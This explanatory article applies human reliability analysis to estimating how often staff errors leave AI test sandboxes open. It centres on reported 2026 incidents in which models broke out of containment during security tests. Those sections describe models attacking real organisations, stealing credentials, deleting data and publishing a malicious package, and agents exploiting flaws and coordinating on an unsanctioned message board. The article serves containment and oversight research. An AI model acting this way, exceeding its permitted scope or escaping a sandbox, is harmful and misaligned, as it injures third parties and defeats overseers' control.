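# Estimating how often staff error will breach AI containment procedures

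## What is being estimated, and in what terms?

AI containment is the set of technical and procedural barriers that keep a model, its actions and its weights within an approved environment. Laboratories rely on it most before a model's release, when they often test the model with some of its safeguards switched off to find out what it can do. People set up most of these barriers by hand, by writing configuration files, editing network rules and granting access to storage, and they sometimes make mistakes. A breach is any state in which a barrier that should be closed is open, whether or not anything has yet passed through it. Human reliability analysis (HRA), a group of methods developed around nuclear weapons and nuclear power, estimates how often people make errors in a given task. It can give a rough estimate of how many containment breaches a laboratory should expect in a year.

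### Contained work in a laboratory

A language model produces text. To let it do anything else, such as run a program it has written, a laboratory connects it to a sandbox, a machine that carries out its commands. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud. The model runs elsewhere, and a controlling program passes its commands to the sandbox. An evaluation run is one attempt by a model at one test task in a sandbox, and a single test may involve thousands of runs.

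The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, publishes its own sandboxing tools. In *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, AISI grades isolation by tooling (what the model may use), host (whether it can access the underlying machine) and network (what it can reach outside, including the internet). The network rules probably give staff the most chances to make mistakes, because the correct settings differ from task to task. One test needs a public software library, another needs a practice target on a private network, and many need no connection.

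*Sandbox Network Isolation* shows how small an edit can open a sandbox to the internet. It is a manual for Hawk, the platform on which METR, an independent evaluation organisation, runs tests. Hawk starts every sandbox with no internet access. At the level called "standard", a task author can open the whole internet with one line in the file that describes the sandbox. Leaving a line out can have the same effect. A task author who puts several containers on a shared network so that they can communicate also gives them internet access, unless the author marks the network as internal. At the level called "strict", the task's file cannot open the internet, and whoever assembles the set of tasks must list the permitted hosts. The operator of the installation chooses which level applies by default. A sandbox's internet access can therefore depend on a task author, the person who launches the tests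 and an operator, who may never have spoken to each other.

Some neighbouring machines stay online by design. Hawk's runner, the program that calls the model and directs the sandbox, has open egress (outbound network traffic) because it has to install software. METR treats the runner as trusted and the sandbox as untrusted, and the barrier is between them.

Model weights, the files of learned numbers that make up a model, need a different kind of protection because anyone who copies them has the model. In May 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described protections that included requiring two people to authorise access to the weights, putting changes through a formal process, and capping outbound traffic so that moving such large files is slow and easy to notice. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that during 2026 the company also cut the number of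 people and automated accounts with standing access and set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default. Security and infrastructure engineers typically maintain these access lists and limits. They presumably make fewer edits than people who write test tasks, but a wrong edit can expose the model itself.

### Errors and their probability

The basic quantity in HRA is the human error probability (HEP):

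HEP = errors made ÷ opportunities to make them

If staff make 1,000 changes to network rules and get 3 of them wrong, the human error probability (HEP) is 3 ÷ 1,000 = 0.003, which is a typical value. *Modeling Impact of Human Errors on the Data Unavailability and Data Loss* (Kishani and Asadi, 2018) draws on values from spaceflight, air traffic control and nuclear regulation. It gives a usual range of 0.001 to 0.1, with most safety-critical and enterprise work between 0.001 and 0.01. For skilled actions, *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012) gives nominal values of about 0.001 to 0.01.

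Counting the errors and the opportunities for them is harder than the division. If each of those 1,000 changes touches ten settings, the same three errors give an HEP of 0.0003 per setting, and anyone who multiplies that figure by the number of changes will underestimate the errors tenfold. The numerator also includes only the errors that somebody found. With only three errors, the estimate is imprecise, and if the changes are independent, a 95% confidence interval around 0.003 runs from roughly 0.0006 to 0.009.

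As Boring explains, "error" covers any action or inaction that makes the system less safe. The term implies no blame, and HRA analysts look for causes mainly in working conditions. The type of error still matters, as the shared network in Hawk shows. An author who knows that the network needs the "internal" mark but forgets to type it has made a slip, which is a failure to carry out a correct plan. If the author instead omits the mark because they believe shared networks are closed to the outside, the plan itself is wrong, and the error is a mistake. The two files may be identical. A reviewer who knows the rule will catch either error, but one who shares the author's false belief will miss the mistake. When Claude models reached the internet during tests in 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributed the cause to a misunderstanding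 with an outside partner. That sounds more like a mistake than a slip, and proofreading might well have missed it.

A violation is a deliberate departure from procedure, usually without intent to harm. For example, a staff member might knowingly skip the required sandbox test before a run because the results are due in the morning. Violations are hard to express as a human error probability (HEP) because the person chooses to commit them, and that choice depends on workload, habit and whether they think anyone will notice.

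Errors also differ in how soon people notice them. In Kishani and Asadi's example, a technician replacing a failed disk pulls out a working one instead. The whole array goes down immediately, so somebody is likely to look for the cause. A latent error goes unnoticed until something makes use of it. Most unintended internet access is latent, because the sandbox still does everything staff wanted it to do. In Anthropic's case, the earliest incidents dated from April and the company found them in July. The opposite error, closing a connection that the task needs, is harmless and usually produces failed connections within minutes, so staff find out about it quickly.

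### From changes to used routes

An HEP alone does not give the number of breaches, since most errors in a configuration file expose nothing. The estimate multiplies five terms:

opportunities per year × HEP × share of errors that open a route × chance that checks miss the error × chance that something uses the route

An open route is an unintended connection from a contained environment to the internet or another outside system. The table applies the chain to an imaginary laboratory. Every value in the table is an illustrative assumption.

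| Term | What it covers | Assumed value | Running result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunities per year | Changes that staff make to sandboxes, network rules and weight storage | 1,000 | 1,000 changes |
| HEP | The probability that one change contains an error | 0.003 | 3 errors |
| Share that open a route | The fraction of errors that create an outside connection; the rest break a task or do nothing | 0.2 | 0.6 open routes, if nobody checks |
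| Chance that checks miss the error | The probability that review, testing and monitoring all fail to catch it in time | 0.5 | 0.3 missed open routes |
| Chance that something uses the route | The probability that a model, or an intruder, sends traffic through while the route is open | 0.1 | 0.03 used routes |

On these assumptions, the laboratory's checks miss an open route about once every three years, and something uses a missed route about once every 33 years. The results are expected counts per year, so they can exceed one. A laboratory that made 20,000 changes a year, with everything else the same, should expect six missed open routes a year.

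The share of errors that open a route out of containment depends heavily on design. At Hawk's strict level, if a task's file requests internet access and the launcher has allowed none, Hawk does not start the run. Forgetting the "internal" mark then delays the work by an afternoon but opens no route. Some evidence also suggests that faulty sandboxes are more common than serious incidents. When Anthropic scanned its recent internal evaluations, it found "various sandboxing misconfigurations that models made use of", none of which led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox.

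Reviewing a change before it takes effect can prevent a breach, while monitoring afterwards can only shorten one. The figure for checks should also cover only errors that open a route out of containment. If a laboratory's reviewers catch half of all errors, but mostly those that break something, their chance of missing an open route is well above one half. Likewise, each term in the chain applies only to the cases left after the terms before it.

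The chance of use is the term that more capable models change most. A route that stays open for months is open to every run in that environment. If each run has a probability p of finding and using it, and runs are independent, the chance that at least one of n runs does so is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.001 and 1,000 runs, that chance is about 0.63, far above the 0.1 in the table. Staff errors elsewhere can also raise p. In the tests behind AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), faulty task prompts sometimes led agents to believe that no solution existed within the permitted scope. Such an error gives a model more reason to look for a route, even though it doesn't open one. AISI thought these errors partly explained what its agents did, though some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions.

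### Open barriers, defeated barriers and permitted access

The chain describes one kind of event, in which staff leave a barrier open. This happened in the Anthropic cases, where, according to the company, the models "had no need to 'hack out' of anything".

A model can also get past a barrier that staff have set up correctly. OpenAI reported that in July 2026 its models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet by exploiting vulnerabilities, some of them previously unknown. A human error probability (HEP) can't describe an unknown software flaw, because there is no count of opportunities on which to base it. Whether the sandbox is strong enough to contain a model with a given level of skill is a question for security testing.

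The people in charge may also grant access on purpose. AISI gave its agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and some of them used it to act against real people and organisations. The open connection was not a breach by the definition above, because nobody had meant it to be closed. AISI misjudged what the models would do with it, and concedes that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

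Press coverage tends to merge configuration errors with newly discovered software flaws. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* grouped the Anthropic and OpenAI cases as avoidable security mistakes, and experts it consulted traced both to preventable weaknesses in test environments that people had built. That may be a fair judgement about responsibility, but it distorts an estimate by adding newly discovered software flaws to a count of configuration errors.

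The boundary between a staff error and a defeated barrier is not always clear. OpenAI's sandboxes had a link to an internal service that supplied software packages, and somebody had judged that link acceptable. The service had its own internet access, which the agents learned to exploit. This could be called a design mistake or a sound barrier that fell to an unusually capable attacker, and I doubt any definition settles which. A workable rule is to count an event in the chain if an ordinary request would have gone through without exploiting any flaw, because the barrier was then already open.

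### Where the method comes from

Alan Swain, a human factors engineer at Sandia, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, presented the first formal HRA method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), at a symposium in 1962. He followed it with a Sandia monograph, *A Method for Performing a Human-Factors Reliability Analysis* (Swain, 1963). Through the 1960s Swain and his colleagues collected records of human performance in the Sandia Human Error Rate Bank, mainly to support the reliability of weapons assembly. According to Boring's review of the method at sixty years, *The Diamond Anniversary of THERP*, Swain had set out the use of THERP for nuclear power plants by 1975, in the American reactor risk study known as WASH-1400, and the finished handbook appeared in 1983, four years after the accident at Three Mile Island. Boring adds that developers still benchmark newer methods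 against THERP.

Even with an error bank, Swain's group had to extrapolate from tasks on which researchers had measured performance to tasks that nobody had measured. Applying HRA to containment requires more extrapolation, because containment has no established error database of its own. The available data are mostly incident records, such as the entry on the Claude cases in the OECD's public monitor, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). Such records provide a count of incidents but not the number of opportunities for error, which is also needed to calculate a rate.

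The large denominators in the companies' reports are the wrong ones for estimating a human error probability (HEP), which requires knowing how many times people set up or changed an environment and how many of those times they got it wrong. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 evaluation runs, but each run is an opportunity for a model to use an open route. Anthropic later put its total at four incidents, all in evaluations that one partner had built, so a single misunderstanding may have caused all four.

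## What happened when test environments were left connected to the internet?

The Israeli company Irregular tests AI models for security risks before release. It had 50 employees when Globes interviewed its co-founder for *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* (2026). Irregular runs some of its tests as capture-the-flag exercises. The tester invents a scenario, such as a fictional company with a private network, hides secret information (the "flag") on one of the machines, and instructs the model to break in and retrieve it. During 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into the systems of real organisations during these exercises because sandboxes that should have been closed were connected to the internet. Anthropic and OpenAI report that the models' instructions ruled out internet access.

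### What the models did outside

Anthropic disclosed three cases on 30 July. It disclosed a fourth on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), and SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* gives further details. OpenAI (2026) described its case on 4 August. Meta confirmed one case on 5 August, and EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) gives some of the details. Google confirmed its cases to the Wall Street Journal on 18 September, and Willison (2026) quotes the Journal's report.

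| Model | Date of test | Runs | Effect on outsiders | Other faults in the set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | January 2026 | 1 | Gained administrator access to a third party's system, changed account settings, read one person's personal information | The model could not abandon an exercise that had become impossible |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 or later | 4, all against one target | Took credentials, downloaded user data in bulk, deleted records | The fictional company's name matched a real domain |
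| Claude Mythos 5 | April 2026 or later | 1 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems ran; entered a security company's database | Scenario documents referred to a real public software registry |
| Anthropic internal research model | April 2026 or later | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | The model could not reach its intended target |
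| OpenAI model, not named | Not published | Not published | Broke into a real website and used credentials found there to operate it | The fictional target's name matched a real domain |
| Meta Muse Spark 1.1 (pre-release) | Early July 2026 | Not published | Accessed information and changed a website's database | Not published |
| Google Gemini | May 2026 | Not published | Entered systems at three companies | Not published |

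Only Anthropic has published how many runs were involved. It reported seven, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, which was long enough that somebody could have stepped in. OpenAI did not name its model. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* lists GPT-5.6 Sol among the models in Irregular's tests, but OpenAI's post names that model only when discussing the UK AI Security Institute's separate tests, so CyberScoop may have confused the two sets of tests.

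Adding up the victims in the right-hand half of the table would probably overcount them. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, models from a few of its customers attacked the same real domain, whose name matched the fictional company's. The website in OpenAI's account may therefore be the one that Opus 4.7 attacked.

### Six months before anyone noticed

The January run is the earliest known use of the open route. SecurityWeek reports that Opus 4.6 found the same way onto the internet as a model in one of the later cases. If so, the error went unnoticed by Irregular and its customers for about six months. The victims gave no warning either. In July, Anthropic reached two of the first three affected organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion.

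On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing its own transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did during a run, two days later. It found suspicious transcripts on the first day and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. By 24 July it had identified three incidents, and on 27 July it notified Irregular and the three organisations. Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July. Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, later told Bloomberg that the firm corrected the fault the same day, according to EconoTimes. Nearly all of the six months had passed before anyone looked for the problem, which then took days to find and probably hours to fix.

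The first search missed a batch of transcripts from environments that had internet access. It covered the 141,006 runs in which Anthropic believed that Claude could have reached the internet, and the company used an AI agent to search them because it wanted to disclose quickly. Anthropic found the missed transcripts, which included the January case, in August while assembling material for METR to examine.

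Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access such as public network addresses. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. Anthropic reports that this review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

That is good evidence that no comparable attack by Claude remains hidden in the material, but weaker evidence about how many routes were open. A transcript records what a model did, so if no model tried to use a sandbox's internet connection, the transcripts may not show that the connection existed. Counting open routes requires inspecting the environments themselves.

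The public count is also a minimum because each company decides what to disclose. Google knew about its cases in July but did not disclose them until the Wall Street Journal asked. It considered disclosure unnecessary because Gemini had not harmed the companies and had stopped each time it determined that the system was real. In early August, Irregular would not tell reporters whether any other clients had the same problem, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Irregular explained in a post later that month that it had waited for "all relevant customers" to comment publicly first. Google confirmed its cases weeks after that post.

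Accounts differ even on when the incidents happened. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) places them all in May. That fits Google's account, but Anthropic's cases begin in January and Meta dates its test to early July.

### The human steps that failed

In every case, the first failure was in setting up the network. Anthropic calls it a misunderstanding with its partner, while Meta and OpenAI call it a misconfiguration. Lahav said in November that the isolation controls "were not configured", in EconoTimes's paraphrase, and cited time pressures. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation that involves thousands of simulations.

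These descriptions could all be true, but they suggest different errors. Irregular gives some exercises internet access on purpose, because real attackers have it and a test without it may be unrealistic. An engineer who thought this exercise was one of those would have made a mistake, while one who knew it should be closed but forgot or ran out of time would have made a slip. The difference matters for the estimate because the two errors have different remedies. Time pressure is a performance-shaping factor, a condition of work that raises or lowers the HEP, and giving staff another day might prevent many slips. It would do little if two organisations had different understandings of what they had agreed. Irregular proposes a clearer process for writing down each exercise's set-up and assumptions, which addresses the misunderstanding.

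Nobody tested the connection beforehand, and Anthropic writes that careful validation of all internet paths before the evaluations would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. Such a test would have caught a slip or a mistake equally well, because it checks what the sandbox can reach, whatever staff believe about it. None of the companies has explained why the test did not happen. The laboratory may have assumed the contractor had checked, while the contractor assumed the laboratory would object if something were wrong. HRA analysts call this dependence, meaning that one party's failure makes the other's more likely, so two sets of staff provide less protection than they would if their failures were independent.

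Anthropic also repeated the false belief in its prompts, telling Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. The company thinks Claude might have behaved differently when it encountered real systems if the prompts had mentioned the connection.

Using a fictional name that matched a real domain was a separate error, and it would have been harmless in a closed network. Irregular says that it normally checks fictional names against existing companies and websites, but that its initial review missed this domain, which was not widely known. The instructions also gave the model the target's internal addresses. In the vast majority of runs, the models stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful they also tried the real domain.

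In three of the four Claude cases, other faults had stopped the exercise from working properly before the model went outside, which gave it a reason to look elsewhere. Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target before it found the real company, and the internal research model could not reach its target at all. Opus 4.6 had disabled its own target by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. When it then tried to abandon the task, a flaw in the set-up prevented it. None of Anthropic's four prompts specified which systems were in scope, and the company thinks a clear statement would probably have kept Claude off the internet in the three cases it reported first. Like the faulty task prompts in AISI's tests, these errors belong in the last term of the chain, and an analyst who counts only errors in network settings would miss them.

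Anthropic concedes that both it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that real-time monitoring would have helped. Irregular says in its defence that the model is supposed to attack something in a hacking exercise, so the logs are full of activity that looks like an attack, and monitoring tools flag most of it. By Irregular's count, the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns.

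This is a fair description of how hard it is to tell a permitted attack from a forbidden one. But in an exercise meant to be closed, traffic to any public address is a sign of trouble, whatever it contains, and a program can look for public addresses without judging the model's intent. Anthropic's second search began this way. Justin Elze, chief technology officer of the security consultancy TrustedSec, objected more bluntly in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. He thinks telling permitted attacks from forbidden ones is essentially a testing firm's job, and he would have expected Irregular to solve the problem before it sold the service.

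For Meta and Google, the public record supports only the first item, an internet connection that Irregular's set-up should have blocked. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (The Star, 2026) quotes a Meta statement that attributed the misconfiguration to Irregular. US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) still questioned Meta's own containment and real-time detection in a letter to the company, and asked how it authorises tests with reduced safeguards. A laboratory that hires a contractor still chooses to switch those safeguards off, so it has its own reasons to check that the sandbox is closed.

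### One issue or several?

Irregular says that all the disclosures concern the same underlying issue, that this issue arose in "a single evaluation scenario", and that the cases are "not materially separate incidents". But Anthropic's July report says that each of its three incidents involved a different fictional scenario, and its descriptions support this, since the software package and the matching company name come from different exercises. Irregular's post discusses the matching name at length but does not discuss the package or the research model's scanning of 9,000 targets.

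Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". He added that Irregular's post also describes internet access as a wider problem behind many incidents at several organisations. He was also dissatisfied with Irregular's explanation of the matching name. Irregular attributes the match to human oversight and to the domain's obscurity, and mentions among its lessons that people keep registering new domains after an exercise has been written. Woodward reads these as a process failure, an unavoidable limitation and an accident of timing, and argues that only one can be the actual cause. The first two seem compatible, since a hurried check is more likely to miss an obscure website. His point about timing is stronger, because Irregular's proposal to recheck names before each run would help most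 if the domain appeared after the exercise was written, and the post does not give the dates needed to tell whether it did.

Woodward also objected to Irregular's assurance that it had no evidence of a breach of any customer's systems. He said the statement was probably true, but its placement could mislead because the victims were outsiders, not Irregular's customers. Zack Korman, who runs the AI security company Embroidery, called the post "full of excuses". The Record noted that Irregular never said how many incidents there were and instead used words such as "several" and "a handful".

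For estimating error rates, the dispute is about what to count as one error. If Irregular's engineers built one faulty template and reused it in several scenarios, they made one error, however many organisations suffered from it. That would be a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several barriers together. If they instead set up each scenario separately and left the connection open each time, they made several errors, which were probably not independent. Nobody has published enough to show which happened.

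Constantin argues that the incidents reflect how suppliers were managed, because they all came from one misconfigured environment. She says they would have been about what models can do if four laboratories had independently lost control of four models. Her argument is persuasive about why the models could reach the internet, but less so about what they did with that access, because they did not all behave alike.

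### Operational failure and misaligned behaviour

In July Anthropic judged its three cases to be closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't act as its developers intend. It based this partly on the contrast with the Hugging Face case, in which OpenAI's agents escaped their environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how those agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack lasting several days. In Anthropic's cases, Claude acted alone, over a connection that staff had left open.

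The other part of the reason was that Claude appeared to have been misled. Its instructions ruled out the internet, and in its written reasoning it repeatedly described the systems it attacked as simulated. Anthropic withdrew this part of the explanation in September. It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote, and it identified two forms of misalignment in the incidents. One was biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

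The new view rests partly on experiments in which Anthropic restarted the models from chosen points in the original transcripts, sometimes after editing the evidence in front of them. When Anthropic made it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 more often acknowledged that it might do harm but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed individual pieces of the evidence, without the history of the run, to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. This suggests that the model could understand the evidence but discounted it when deep in its task.

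Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed, almost without question, that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as a simulation. SecurityWeek reports that Opus 4.6 treated the systems it attacked as part of the sanctioned exercise in 87% of its reasoning, and raised the possibility that they belonged to an unrelated third party in only 1%.

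Anthropic's two judgements are compatible because they concern different steps in the same sequence. Staff left the internet connection open, and Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. What happened next depended on the model. Gemini stopped when it determined that it was inside a real company's systems, and Anthropic's research model eventually did the same, while Opus 4.7 carried on. Harm on this scale required both the open connection and a model that kept going. In the chain, the model's conduct affects only the fifth term, the chance of use.

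That fifth term is hard to estimate, even for a single model. The research model's decision to stop looked reassuring in July, but when Anthropic reran the end of its transcript, the model continued the attack in most of the reruns. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The simulation was designed to reproduce the temptation, so these percentages are far higher than the chance that an ordinary run would use an open route. But they indicate that the same staff error can be considerably more or less dangerous depending on which model a laboratory is testing.

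## How is an error probability assigned to a laboratory task?

AI laboratories have not published the counts that an outside analyst would need to calculate an HEP directly. The analyst can instead use an HRA method, which takes an error rate for a broadly similar task, usually from a nuclear plant, and adjusts it for the laboratory's working conditions. THERP, SPAR-H and HEART are three established methods, and the imaginary laboratory can try each on one of three routine jobs: setting up a sandbox, writing an egress rule and transferring model weights. For these jobs, the resulting values replace the laboratory's placeholder HEP of 0.003 for every change. They are still illustrative because most of the working conditions are assumptions, although Irregular's account of its own work supports some of them.

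### Setting up a sandbox with THERP

In *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Kelly and Boring (2009) explain how to use THERP. The analyst divides the task into subtasks, finds the closest entry for each in the handbook's tables, and reads off its nominal HEP, the error rate expected under ordinary conditions. The analyst then multiplies that rate by 1, 2, 4, 5 or 10 to allow for stress, the type of task and the worker's experience, and adjusts it again if failing one subtask makes failing the next more likely. Finally, the analyst adds up the probabilities of all the sequences of successes and failures in which the whole task fails. Kelly and Boring warn that analysts often misapply THERP by assigning one probability to the whole task without modelling the subtasks.

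Suppose engineers at the imaginary laboratory set up each sandbox from a written procedure in which 12 steps matter for safety. The steps are assumptions, though several correspond to faults in the 2026 incidents or to settings in METR's Hawk.

| Step | Likely effect of leaving it out |
|---|---|
| Start from the current approved template | Old settings return, including any that were too open |
| Set the network level to closed | The sandbox may start with internet access |
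| Mark any shared network as internal | Containers on that network can reach the internet |
| Delete permitted hosts left over from the last test | The model can reach systems this test does not need |
| Restrict name lookups to internal servers | Lookups can carry data out |
| Point software installation at an internal mirror | Installation fails and staff notice |
| Remove stored passwords and access keys | The model can log in to other systems if it reaches them |
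| Block the cloud provider's credential service | The model can obtain the machine's own permissions |
| Check fictional names against real domains | The model may attack a real organisation if the network is open |
| State the permitted targets in the prompt | The model has less reason to stay inside |
| Switch on logging of outbound traffic | Staff cannot see a breach |
| Set a time at which the sandbox shuts down | Any open route stays open longer |

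Boring and Blackman (2007), in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, give the handbook's HEP for a written procedure as 0.001 per step if the procedure is short and 0.003 if it has more than ten steps. Both values assume that workers tick off each step as they complete it. The handbook gives 0.01 for a long procedure without a tick-off list, and an analyst should use the same value if engineers fill in the list afterwards from memory.

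If omissions are independent, the chance of leaving out at least one of the 12 steps is:

With a tick-off list: 1 − (1 − 0.003)¹² = 0.035

Without one: 1 − (1 − 0.01)¹² = 0.11

That is about one faulty set-up in 28 with the list and one in nine without it. Fewer than half of the omissions in the table would open a route by themselves, and the third term of the chain accounts for that. Omissions may come in clusters, since an engineer who is interrupted could miss several steps in a row. Clustering would lower the probability of a faulty set-up below 0.035 but make the faulty set-ups worse.

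The ratio between the two totals is probably more reliable than either total. In the draft edition of *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, Swain and Guttmann (1980) judged their probabilities adequate for comparing equipment, procedures and practices within one plant, and for rough comparisons between plants. A laboratory deciding whether a tick-off list is worth having is making a similar comparison within one site, but estimating how many of its sandboxes are faulty requires more than Swain and Guttmann claimed for their probabilities, which were also meant for a different industry.

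The 0.035 also assumes that the engineer is experienced and under no unusual stress. THERP doubles the HEP for skilled staff doing step-by-step work under a heavy task load, which gives 0.006 per step and 0.07 for the set-up. Doubling the per-step HEP for work without a tick-off list gives 0.22 for the set-up. So a hurried engineer without a list is about six times as likely to leave something out as an unhurried engineer with one, and the lack of a list accounts for more of the difference than the hurry does.

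Because the table's values change at ten steps, splitting the same procedure into two lists of six qualifies every step for the short-list value of 0.001 and lowers the total from 0.035 to 0.012. Shorter lists may well help, but a real error rate does not drop by two-thirds when a list goes from eleven steps to ten. An analyst who reports a reduction of this size should check that it comes from a change in the work and not from the table's cutoff.

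These totals cover only omissions. Staff can also carry out a step and get it wrong, as with Irregular's check of the fictional name. The handbook has separate tables for such errors, and many of its values for simple actions are about 0.001. Adding 0.001 to each step's error probability raises the total from 0.035 to 0.047. A false belief is harder to include, because an engineer who thinks the exercise is supposed to have internet access can tick off every step without omitting any.

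### Writing an egress rule with SPAR-H

SPAR-H, short for Standardized Plant Analysis Risk–Human Reliability Analysis, covers errors of judgement more fully. Its developers at what is now Idaho National Laboratory released the first version in 1995 as a simplification of THERP. The analyst decides whether the task involves judgement, action or both, and rates eight performance-shaping factors (PSFs), rather than matching each step to a table as in THERP.

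An egress rule lists the outside addresses that a sandbox may reach. To write one, the engineer has to decide which addresses the test needs (judgement) and then type the rule correctly (action). The nominal HEP is 0.01 for judgement, which SPAR-H documents call "diagnosis", and 0.001 for action. Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011), in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, advise analysts to include both parts unless they can justify leaving one out, because people rarely act without first deciding something. Adding the two gives 0.011 for one rule under ordinary conditions.

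Both rates come from control-room work. Boring and Blackman trace the 0.01 to THERP's value for operators who have 30 minutes to diagnose an abnormal event. The 0.001 matches the values for several errors in simple actions, including operating a switch wrongly and misreading a meter. Typing a network address is reasonably similar to these actions. Deciding what a test needs has little in common with diagnosing a reactor fault, so the 0.01 rate for judgement is less well supported.

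The analyst then rates the PSFs. Whaley and colleagues want an adverse rating only if there is enough information to justify it and the condition drives performance. Otherwise the PSF's multiplier stays at 1. The table shows the adverse multipliers and the ratings assumed for an engineer at the imaginary laboratory writing a rule under conditions like Irregular's.

| PSF | Adverse multipliers | Rating | Reason |
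|---|---|---|---|
| Available time | Barely adequate 10; inadequate sets the HEP to 1 | 1 | Writing the rule takes a small part of the time allowed |
| Stress | High 2; extreme 5 | 2 | Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours for an evaluation with thousands of simulations |
| Complexity | Moderate 2; high 5 | 2 | The environments have many components, and parameters differ between experiments |
| Experience and training | Low 10 for judgement, 3 for action | 1 | No information |
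| Procedures | Poor 5; incomplete 20; not available 50 | 5 | Irregular has promised clearer documentation of each exercise's set-up and assumptions |
| Ergonomics (tools and displays) | Poor 10; missing or misleading 50 | 1 | No information |
| Fitness for duty | Degraded 5; unfit sets the HEP to 1 | 1 | No information |
| Work processes | Poor 2 for judgement, 5 for action | 1 | An adverse rating might count the same misunderstanding twice |

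The product of the ratings is 2 × 2 × 5 = 20. Multiplying directly gives 0.2 for judgement and 0.02 for action. With larger ratings the same multiplication could give a probability above one, so SPAR-H includes a correction:

HEP = (nominal HEP × PSF product) ÷ (nominal HEP × (PSF product − 1) + 1)

For judgement this is 0.2 ÷ 1.19 = 0.168, and for action 0.02 ÷ 1.019 = 0.020. The total is about 0.19, or nearly one rule in five. Under the standard SPAR-H worksheets, the correction applies whenever three or more PSFs are adverse. Whaley and colleagues apply it only if the uncorrected HEP would exceed one, which gives a total of 0.22 here.

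The choice of ratings makes a much larger difference. Each row of the next table shows how a different analyst might reasonably rate the same rule, given the same known facts.

| Change to the ratings | Reason for the change | Total HEP |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.19 |
| Stress 1 instead of 2 | Staff expect the deadline and are used to it | 0.11 |
| Available time 10 and stress 1 | The deadline leaves no time to spare | 0.59 |
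| Procedures 20 instead of 5 | The specification omits whether the test should be closed | 0.52 |
| Procedures 1, work processes 2 and 5 | The specification is sound, but the two organisations did not discuss it | 0.09 |
| Procedures 1 | The specification is clear | 0.04 |

A stress rating of 2 seems defensible, but the evidence for it is thin. Whaley and colleagues reserve high stress mainly for situations outside what people have experienced or trained for, and would rate stress as nominal in an expected situation, even one that causes some anxiety. Irregular describes its short deadlines as typical, which suggests that its engineers are used to them. However, excessive workload counts as stress under the guidance, and Irregular's chief executive cited time pressure after the incidents.

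The available time factor compares the time a task needs with the time staff have for it, while perceived time pressure counts as stress. An analyst who enters the deadline as barely adequate time will multiply the error probability by 10, where the guidance supports 2 at most. Entering it under both factors would count one cause twice. Whaley and colleagues repeatedly warn against this because the factors affect one another: poor training makes a task seem complex, complexity uses up time, and lack of time causes stress.

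SPAR-H also gives credit for extra time: the analyst may divide the judgement HEP by 100 if people have more than twice the time they need, and more than 30 minutes. The laboratory should not claim this credit, even though an engineer who has two days to write a rule that takes 20 minutes would appear to qualify. Boring and Blackman show that the credit corresponds to diagnosing a plant fault within a day instead of within half an hour. In a control room, new readings during the extra hours can expose a wrong diagnosis. An unintended connection is usually a latent error, which waiting does not reveal.

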